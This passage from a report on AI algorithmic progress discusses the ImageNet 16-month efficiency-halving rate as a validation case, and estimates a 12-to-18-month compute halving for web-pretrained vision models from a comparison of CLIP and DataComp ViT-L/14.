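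Anyone with a single modern graphics processor can repeat the ImageNet measurement, whereas outsiders can't check most figures from AI companies. The 16-month rate is therefore a good test of whether a method for estimating algorithmic progress gives sensible answers when the truth is known. It is a poor central estimate for general AI systems, and it isn't a safe lower bound either, because language-model recipes improved more slowly than this between 2019 and 2025.

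### No trend yet for web-pretrained vision models

Nobody appears to have published a multi-year efficiency trend for vision models pretrained on web data. Forecasters who need a number for vision still use the ImageNet estimates.

Published results allow a crude substitute. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 of 2021 and the DataComp ViT-L/14 of 2023 took the same compute to train, but the zero-shot error on ImageNet was 24.5% for the first and 20.8% for the second. With the scaling exponents Cherti and colleagues fitted (−0.16 for OpenAI's data and −0.11 for LAION's), matching that improvement through compute alone would have taken 2.8 to 4.4 times as much. The models came out a little over two years apart, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halved roughly every 12 to 18 months.

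That range includes the ImageNet rate, but this is mostly a coincidence. The calculation uses only two models and leaves out the compute used for filtering. Hernandez and Brown measured gains on a fixed dataset, whereas here the architecture and training method barely changed and almost all of the gain came from the choice of images and captions.
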